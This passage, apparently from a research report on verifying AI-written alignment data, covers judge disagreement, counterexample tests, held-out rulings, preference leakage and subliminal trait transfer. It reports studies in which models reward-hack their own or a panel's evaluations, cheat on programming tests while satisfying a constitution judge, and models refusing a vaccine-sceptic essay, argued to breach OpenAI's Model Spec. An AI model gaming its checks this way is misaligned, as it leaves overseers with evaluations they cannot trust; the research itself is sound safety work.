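The judges' agreement was less than halfway from chance to perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked examples and attribute most of the disagreements to differences in interpretation, not carelessness. In one, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the assistant gave a simplified educational example. Claude and o3 had read the same text, but Claude accepted the answer while o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer that the assistant was not a licensed financial professional. Each judge was stricter than the others in some cases and more lenient in others, so changing a cut-off would not have made them agree.

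Short rules cause similar problems. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five models from three developers apply them to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. "Demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was among the five rules the models disagreed on most.

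He and colleagues then tried to reduce this disagreement with methods of interpretation borrowed from law. They told all five judges to read a rule narrowly by its text, broadly by its purpose, or according to one of ten more specific legal conventions. Most of these instructions reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of them helped. The team also had a model rewrite rules so that different methods of interpretation would give the same verdict more often.

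Judges can agree more often and still misunderstand the rule. If a developer tells every judge to read "say how sure you are" broadly, they may all conclude that every answer needs a caution. Rewriting the rule as "end every answer with a caution" would produce nearly perfect agreement on something the developer never wanted. Someone who knows the intended meaning therefore has to approve the new wording.

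### Building a counterexample

A developer who suspects a misreading can test for it directly with a *counterexample*, a case built so that the misreading gives a visibly wrong answer. The developer can do this in four steps.

1. Write the suspected misreading as a rule precise enough to apply, such as "every answer must contain a caution". A critic's comment or a dispute between judges may suggest one.
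2. Have a person or another model build pairs of cases that differ in one feature and on which the two rules give different verdicts.
3. Have people who know the intended rule decide each case, without telling them which verdict supports which reading.
4. Give the cases to the writer, the judge and the trained model, and compare the results with the people's rulings.

He et al. automated part of this. They looked for conversations in which a model gave opposite verdicts when told to read a rule narrowly and broadly, then checked which verdict it gave when not told how to read the rule. All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average, although most leaned toward the narrow one on a few rules. The method shows how a model reads a rule by default, but a person still has to decide whether that reading is right.

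One pair for "say how sure you are" uses the leap-year question with two answers that differ only in the caution. The last two rows of the table are controls on which both rules agree.

| Question and answer | Intended rule | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Leap year: "366." | Accept | Reject |
| Leap year: "366, but I may be mistaken, so please check." | Reject | Accept |
| Wedding weather: "It will be dry." | Reject | Reject |
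| Wedding weather: "Probably dry, since June usually is there, but no forecast reaches that far." | Accept | Accept |

A judge that gets the controls right and both leap-year answers wrong has almost certainly adopted the misreading. If it gets the controls wrong too, it may just be a poor judge. The developer should count a pair as passed only when both verdicts are right. A judge that accepts everything gets half of the individual verdicts right but passes no pairs, and one that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten pairs.

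The developer should also vary the length of the answers. In this pair the plain answer is shorter, so a judge that is biased against short answers would seem to have misread the rule. A second pair could compare a long plain answer, perhaps explaining why leap years exist, with a short cautious one.

The writer gets the question and the rule, and the developer counts how many of, say, 20 answers contain a caution. If the writer fails and the judge passes, filtering can still remove bad conversations, as long as enough good ones remain. If both fail, the data are self-confirming on this rule. If only the trained model fails, the problem is what it learned in training.

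*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed a similar method for language processing, in which experts alter test items slightly to see whether a model's answers change when the correct answers do. It recommends that the people who created a data set make the alterations, because they know best what it was supposed to test. For a specification, that would be whoever wrote the rule. The paper distinguishes these *contrast sets* from adversarial examples, in which an alteration changes the model's answer although the correct answer stays the same.

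### Rulings made before generation

A *held-out interpretation* is a human ruling on how the specification applies to a case, made before data generation and kept out of it. Unlike a counterexample, it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular misreading. People decide a few hundred cases, write down their reasons and seal the results. The developer then mixes the cases in with the writer's ordinary prompts and compares the resulting conversations with the rulings. If the developer leaves these conversations out of training, the same cases can later test the trained model.

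The people's agreement with one another limits how well anyone can do on such a test. Suppose two people each match the developer's intention on a share *p* of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with each other on

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

of the cases. If they agree on 82 percent, *p* is 90 percent, and even a judge that applied the rule perfectly would match either person's rulings only 90 percent of the time. A judge that matched 97 percent would probably be sharing that person's mistakes. Using the majority ruling of three such people raises the ceiling to about 97 percent. If the people share a misreading, they will agree more often and the calculated ceiling will be too high.

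Sealed rulings need protection from later edits and accidental leaks. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, freeze their test plans and compute a hash for each, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026), the original names of faulty test records included the type of fault, which gave away the labels. The researchers now keep everything except the judge's permitted inputs behind a barrier. To test the barrier, they put a unique marker in every answer field and check that none appears in the judge's requests, logs or output.

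A model may also guess a sealed ruling. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that hidden human labels stop protecting a test when a model can predict them, and suggests measuring how predictable they are by having a model try. The developer wants the model writing the data to predict rulings from the rule, but a ruling it can predict without seeing the rule is weak evidence of how it reads the rule. The developer can first run every case without the specification, then give more weight to the cases the model gets wrong.

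The rulings are also no longer held out once someone uses them to improve the writer's instructions or the judge's scoring guide. A developer can use half of them for such revisions and keep the other half held out.

### Who wrote the answers in ConstitutionEval

The nearest published example is ConstitutionEval, the multiple-choice test from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Its 678 questions cover all 35 articles of that project's constitution. Each question has four options, only one of which is supposed to comply with the constitution.

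Two Claude Sonnet 5 agents wrote the scenarios, options and designated answers for all but eight questions. The team wrote those eight because Claude's safety filter blocked questions on dangerous capabilities. A judge model with the constitution then had to pick the same single option when the options were shown in three different orders, which it did for 98 to 100 percent of questions. Three co-authors reviewed 60 questions and agreed with the designated answer every time. By the rule of three, these reviewers could still reject up to 5 percent of the answers, or about 34. Because only one person reviewed each question, the review doesn't measure how often people agree with one another.

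The team also used a form of *adversarial data collection*, building test items around a model's mistakes. An AI agent rewrote easy questions after seeing how a small Gemma model answered them. The team kept a revision only if the small model did worse on it and a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, could still answer it without seeing the constitution. The second condition makes answers less likely to depend on a quirk of wording, but it also removes questions that only the constitution's wording could settle, which are the most likely to expose a misreading of it.

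On a sample of 240 ConstitutionEval questions, two strong models got 94.2 and 92.9 percent right without the constitution. The first got 98.3 percent right with it, a gain of only about four points. ConstitutionEval is suitable for testing whether a small model has absorbed the constitution's values, as the team intended, but it would be a weak test of whether a strong writer had misread a particular article.

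The format can also hide disagreement. In one question, a town wants more households to join a composting program. The right answer is to share the data and let people decide. One of the wrong answers is to give each household a free food-scrap bin before asking it to pledge, because the gift creates a sense of debt. A reviewer could choose the right answer and still think the gift was acceptable. A developer who wanted to know whether people find such gifts acceptable would have to ask them about that option separately.

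People should also be able to answer "the rule doesn't settle this". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two abstract values. Every model gave one of these answers in at least 48 percent of comparisons, and some always did. A forced choice would have recorded a definite preference in each of these cases. The study tested models, but people who must choose between "accept" and "reject" could give the same false impression of certainty.

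### What these checks cost

The table gives the estimated cost of each check for a specification with 40 rules and 34,000 tokens. As before, people cost $50 an hour and a judge's verdict costs 2 cents, but each verdict here costs another 34 cents for reading the whole specification at 2024 prices. The estimate for the search for disagreement is based on 1,000 requests, five answers to each, three judges, and ten minutes of human reading for each of the 51 requests on which every answer fails. The estimate for the counterexamples is based on three suspected misreadings per rule, one pair for each misreading, and six minutes per case. The estimate for the held-out rulings is based on 200 cases, with three people spending ten minutes on each.

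| Check | Human time | Human cost | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for disagreement | 8.5 hours | $425 | $5,400 |
| Counterexamples | 24 hours | $1,200 | $86 per judge |
| Held-out rulings | 100 hours | $5,000 | $72 per judge |

These figures leave out the cost of writing the cases and generating the answers. Even so, all three checks together cost far less than the $250,000 estimated earlier for reading every conversation. The rulings can also be reused for later data sets, as long as the specification stays the same and nobody tunes a model against them.

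### When people disagree and when judges agree

People also disagree about what a rule means, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions dividing their judges are subjective for humans too. But a split among people is still useful, because it shows the developer where the rule needs a decision. The rule's author can make that decision and record it to guide later cases, much as earlier rulings guide courts. AI constitutions usually lack the records of debate that help courts interpret a law, as He and colleagues point out.

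The developer may also leave the rule open on purpose. A vague standard, as He et al. accept, can adapt better than a precise rule to situations nobody foresaw. In that case, the data should include several reasonable readings, and the developer can check that the model writing the data hasn't chosen the same one every time.

Another limitation of counterexamples, shared with planted errors, is that they cover only the misreadings somebody has imagined. The paper on contrast sets similarly acknowledges that a good score on them gives only an upper bound on how well a model's decisions match the correct ones. Held-out rulings on ordinary requests are less limited in this way. If a misreading changes the verdict on 2 percent of requests, a random sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one of those requests. The sample would probably miss a misreading that affects one request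 in 10,000.

Disagreement between judges is better evidence of a problem than agreement is of soundness. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same answer, either one of them is wrong or the rule doesn't settle the case, but judges who agree may both be wrong. For example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a search for disagreement would have missed the request. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusal broke the Model Spec's instruction to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. This is debatable, since the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy. But besides the models' agreement, the team could point to OpenAI's own ruling on a comparable case, an example in the Model Spec in which the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment.

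One disagreement between judges can be stronger evidence about a rule than one agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of rules are ambiguous or misread, and that two judges disagree on 40 percent of test cases under those rules and on 5 percent under the other rules because of random slips. A single disagreement then raises the chance that a rule has a problem from 10 to 47 percent, while a single agreement lowers it only to 6.6 percent. If the judges' errors are correlated, further agreements would lower it less than this example suggests.

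Disagreement between judges is much less informative when the judges are inconsistent. In a study by Grynets and colleagues, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. If judges' errors caused disagreement on 20 percent of cases under sound rules, a single disagreement would raise the chance of a problem to only 18 percent. A developer can reduce this noise by running each judge several times on a case and sending the case to the rule's author only if each judge's own verdict stays the same.

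## Training experiments: whether outside checks change the resulting model

An outside check can find flaws in alignment data without improving the model trained on it. The flaws may be too few to matter, or a later stage of training may undo the benefit. The surest way to find out whether a check helps is to train several models on data that went through different checks and compare the models.

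### The direct comparison

Suppose a developer makes three copies of the writer's 50,000 conversations. The writer judges the first copy itself, and a judge from another model family judges the second. People who know the intended rules audit a sample of the third, and the developer removes or repairs the kinds of flaws they find. The developer then trains the same starting model on each copy with the same settings, and tests all three resulting models on held-out rulings that no writer or checker, human or model, has seen.

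The three data sets have to be the same size, or the comparison would partly measure the effect of quantity. In the running example, a judge that shares the writer's misreading keeps the 48,000 conversations that include a caution, while a judge that reads the rule correctly might keep only the 1,400 plain answers about settled matters. A fourth model, trained on an equally large random sample of unchecked conversations, would show whether any of the checks helped. The developer should also repeat the process a few times, because the same procedure can produce different models on different runs.

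The rulings would probably cost less than the data collection and training. Suppose one model matches the rulings 80 percent of the time and another 85 percent, and only one of the two matches on 13 percent of the cases. The developer would then need about 400 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which would cost $10,000 at the earlier estimate of $25 per case. Each extra round of data collection and training can cost much more, which is why McAleese and colleagues left a comparable question about CriticGPT's settings open.

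### Rewards from several judges

One experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes close to comparing self-judging with a panel, using grade-school math problems with an answer key. A model was first trained with its own evaluations of its solutions as the reward. Accuracy rose, then collapsed with longer training because the model had learned to exploit errors in its evaluations, which is known as *reward hacking*. When the reward combined the evaluations of several models, it rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept increasing. The model had apparently found wrong solutions that the panel accepted.

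A filter on finished conversations should be harder to exploit in this way, because it can only choose among texts the writer has already produced. The experiment is therefore a better guide to pipelines that use judges' scores as a reward during training than to those that only filter.

Researchers had found a similar limit three years earlier with *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five small language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two with different original seeds each picked the best of 16 answers for summarization or general helpfulness, they disagreed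 more than half the time.

The team combined the scores of reward models in groups of five. When reward models picked the best of many summaries, the selected summary beat the starting model's ordinary output 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared a seed from the earliest stage of training, and 90 percent with five that did not. Training against a group with different seeds also led to reward hacking less often. Using different seeds therefore helped, even though all the reward models had learned from the same human choices.

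But five kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member of the group rewarded them. Models trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of the answers people had preferred. Models trained to summarize well doubled the length of their summaries and copied much more from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Judges are especially likely to miss such omissions.

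Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models in a group disagree usefully about borderline answers but make the same mistakes on answers unlike any in their training data. Training pushes a model toward those unfamiliar answers. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about reward-model groups in 2023, but their labels came from a model rather than from people.

The team also saw less reward hacking when the final test was a large reward model trained on the same human choices as the other reward models than when it was a separate language model that had not learned from those choices. In the direct comparison, a test that shares training data with one of the judges could likewise hide that judge's failures.

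Later work has mostly made groups of reward models more efficient or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some teams attaching several small scoring components to one shared model and others averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. These changes save computing power, but a shared model or shared training data could still give every component the same error.

### When the judge is related to the writer

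A judge can favor a model because it learned from a model related to the judge, even if the judge never trained it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a *student*, a smaller model from another developer, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

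Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the share of comparisons that writer *i*'s student wins when model *j* is the judge. For a pair of models *i* and *j*, the average win rate of *i*'s student is

*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)] / 2,

and the leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *M*(*i*, *j*)] / *M*(*i*, *j*).

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60 percent and the other judge gives that student 40 percent, the score is 20 percent. The team varied the relation between writer and judge for one pair of model families, GPT and Gemini, with a Mistral model as the student.

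| Relation between writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the writer was a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini. Although the writer and the judge came from different developers, the student trained on the writer's data benefited almost as much as if the judge had written the data. A developer who chooses a judge only because it comes from a different company could therefore get little independence. The last row may understate the relation's effect, because its judges were older models (GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0), and less consistent verdicts would lower the score.

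A score near zero doesn't establish independence either. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1 percent with one student and 1.7 percent with the other. Both judges may have been fair, or both may have favored the same student. The score can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the difference between the two judges.

One version of the experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the judge. The team first trained students on conversations written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then only chose between pairs of answers, and the students trained on those choices. The leakage score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent when the two models had written the answers. Changing the judge apparently changed the resulting model, but much less than changing the writer did. The result doesn't show which student was better, because the only graders were the two judges whose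 choices had trained them.

Much of the leakage was stylistic. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking them to identify those answers would not expose the problem.

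Li and colleagues measured judges' opinions of the students, not the students' values, so their results are most relevant to how a developer should grade the models in the direct comparison. If the model that wrote the data or a closely related model does the grading, the model trained on self-judged data could win because its answers sound familiar to the grader.

### Training against a constitution judge

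Two experiments from 2026 trained models on written rules and then tested whether the training held up. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained on a five-rule constitution that included being honest, avoiding serious harm and never gaming an evaluation. Training began with documents about the rules, followed by filtered answers to questions about them. In the last stage, the model was rewarded when a Claude judge found that its answers followed the constitution.

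The judge's reward taught the model some rules very well. After the last stage, the model almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, as its constitution required. But on a separate test of lying, the model lied less after the first two stages, and then, after training with the judge, lied nearly as often as the original model. The judge may have rewarded answers that sounded honest without making the model honest elsewhere. However, the same stage also included mathematics, programming and general chat, so the judge may not have caused the increase in lying.

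The team then rewarded the model for breaking its rules. In one experiment, a second judge rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. The original gpt-oss-20b, which had no constitution training, gave harmful answers to 8 percent of new disguised requests before the experiment and 82 percent after 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution reached 60 percent after 60 steps and were about level with the original by 120. When the constitution judge continued to score some of the other prompts, the figure at 120 steps was still 65 percent, so its scoring only partly offset the bad reward.

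In a second experiment, the team rewarded the model for cheating to pass programming tests. About a quarter of each training step consisted of conversations in which the constitution judge scored answers to questions about the rules, including the rule against gaming a measure of success. These conversations didn't reduce cheating on new programming tasks; the model could satisfy the judge in conversation and still cheat when it wrote code.

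These rewards were deliberately artificial, and a developer would try to avoid them. The experiments also varied the constitution and the later rewards, but not the judge used in training. The findings held when the team rescored its main results with other judges, which is evidence that the measurements were sound. But this doesn't show how the model would have turned out if it had been trained with a different judge.

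### Correct examples that leave out a rule

Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a charter for assigning ships to crews, followed by worked examples. The charter had seven clauses that could decide a choice. All seven appeared in the documents, but only five ever decided the outcome in the examples. A program applied the charter to produce the right answer for each example, so even a perfect judge would have accepted every one.

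The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. On cases that depended on the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a version trained without the charter documents. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The documents helped but didn't make up for the missing examples. When the team replaced documents that demonstrated the two clauses with ones that only described them, the gain shrank.

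This is some of the clearest evidence that an omission from a data set carries over to the model. Counting the examples that depended on each clause would have shown that no examples depended on two of them.

The same study also found the reverse of its earlier result, in which a few profit-seeking examples largely overrode the charter. A model first trained on documents about maximizing profit chose profit in 92 percent of conflicts. Replacing 2 percent of its examples with ones that favored the charter reduced that to 46 percent. In another version, 10 percent of the examples favored the charter, 10 percent favored profit and the rest fit both. This mix weakened the model's original motive, whether that was profit or the charter, so contradictory errors may do harm even when evenly balanced. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the invented shipping world is much simpler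 than a real constitution.

The study varied what the data contained in its main experiments and didn't compare ways of checking the documents. Models from OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Google each wrote and revised their own documents, and one of the OpenAI models then reviewed them. The documents by the Zhipu and Google models therefore had a reviewer from another developer.

### Traits that reading cannot reveal

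The hidden traits described at the start can spread through *subliminal learning*. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, another copy of the model named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether this could happen in ordinary prose when the content was fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge discarded any paraphrase it scored 0.95 or lower out of 1 for faithfulness, and another filter removed words connected with the animal. A second judge checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2 percent.

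A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The effects for elephants and wolves were 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance. The dolphin effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences described dolphins as vicious or ugly.

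Both judges and the model that wrote the paraphrases came from OpenAI, and no independent group of people rated the paraphrases. A judge from another model family would probably still have accepted most of them, because they followed the instructions and the team's own inspection found very few that softened or reversed the original meaning.

The effect may depend heavily on how the developer trains the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* limits how complex a change it can make. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on number lists from a model with a preference for wolves, it named them in 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the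 parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. When the team tested the same Qwen model without the system prompt used in training, wolves appeared in at most about 13 percent of answers at any rank. The team concludes that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of training settings. That conclusion doesn't directly explain the paraphrase results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models. It also doesn't rule out a problem for teams that use add-ons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, every stage used an add-on of rank 32, and gpt-oss-20b trained on answers it had written itself.

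The evidence across model families is mixed. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) used a more sensitive measure, the change in the probability of each possible answer, and found a consistent pattern in five models, including Llama 3.1. In both studies, the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it started from the same parameters.

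The evidence on whether traits pass between model families is less clear. According to Gisler and colleagues, a 2025 study by Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different base models, but the text still contained associations with the trait after filtering. A careful reader might therefore have noticed them. If hidden transfer requires a shared starting model, a developer could reduce the risk by having a model from another family write the data. Using a judge from another family wouldn't have the same effect, because the original model would still write the text.

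### Testing the writer and the trained model

A developer has to look for hidden traits in the models rather than in the data, starting with the model that will write the data, before it generates anything. If that model flatters users or favors its developer's products in ordinary conversation, its data may pass the habit on to a model trained on it, whatever the data is about. Gisler and colleagues suggest running this kind of test and recording which model wrote each piece of data.

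After training, the developer can compare the model with its starting version. Any part of the training could have caused a difference between them, so a better comparison also includes a copy of the starting version trained on similar data from a writer without the suspected trait. The tests should use the system prompt from training as well as others, because the effect can disappear when the prompt changes.

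Tests should also cover more than the trait the developer expects. Zhao and Zhong gave writers a favorite color, city or animal from lists of 30 and measured how much the trained model's preference for each item rose. In 75.3 percent of their 900 tests, another item gained more than the writer's favorite. For example, a writer that preferred emerald could raise the trained model's preference for green more than for emerald. If the gains were random, another item would come first about 97 percent of the time, so the favorite still had a clear advantage. A test for one precise form of flattery could similarly miss a related habit, such as reluctance to correct users.

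A developer may not know which trait to suspect at all. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose looking for it in the changes to the trained model's parameters. The same writer produces data for several unrelated tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the starting model on each. The task skills should change the copies by different amounts, while a trait that the writer puts into everything should change them all in much the same way. For each direction of change, the team defines

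inconsistency = variance across tasks / (average change)².

Suppose a trait changes the parameters by an average of 1 unit, with a variance of 0.04, and a skill changes them by an average of 3 units, with a variance of 9. The trait's changes are more consistent, because variance divided by the squared average is 0.04 for the trait and 1 for the skill. A plain average of the changes would still mostly reflect the skill. The method divides each average by its variance, which gives the trait a weight of 25 and the skill a weight of one-third. Exaggerating the resulting change makes the model mention the trait even in unrelated conversations, where a person can recognize it.

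The method found hidden preferences for certain animals without anyone specifying what to look for, and removing the change it identified suppressed those preferences with little loss of skill. Like most work on the subject, it assumes that the model writing the data and the model trained on it share a starting model. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. Alignment data pose a further difficulty because the developer wants the writing model to pass on a consistent character. An intended trait such as honesty would also change every copy in much the same way, so a person would still have to decide which inherited traits the developer intended.
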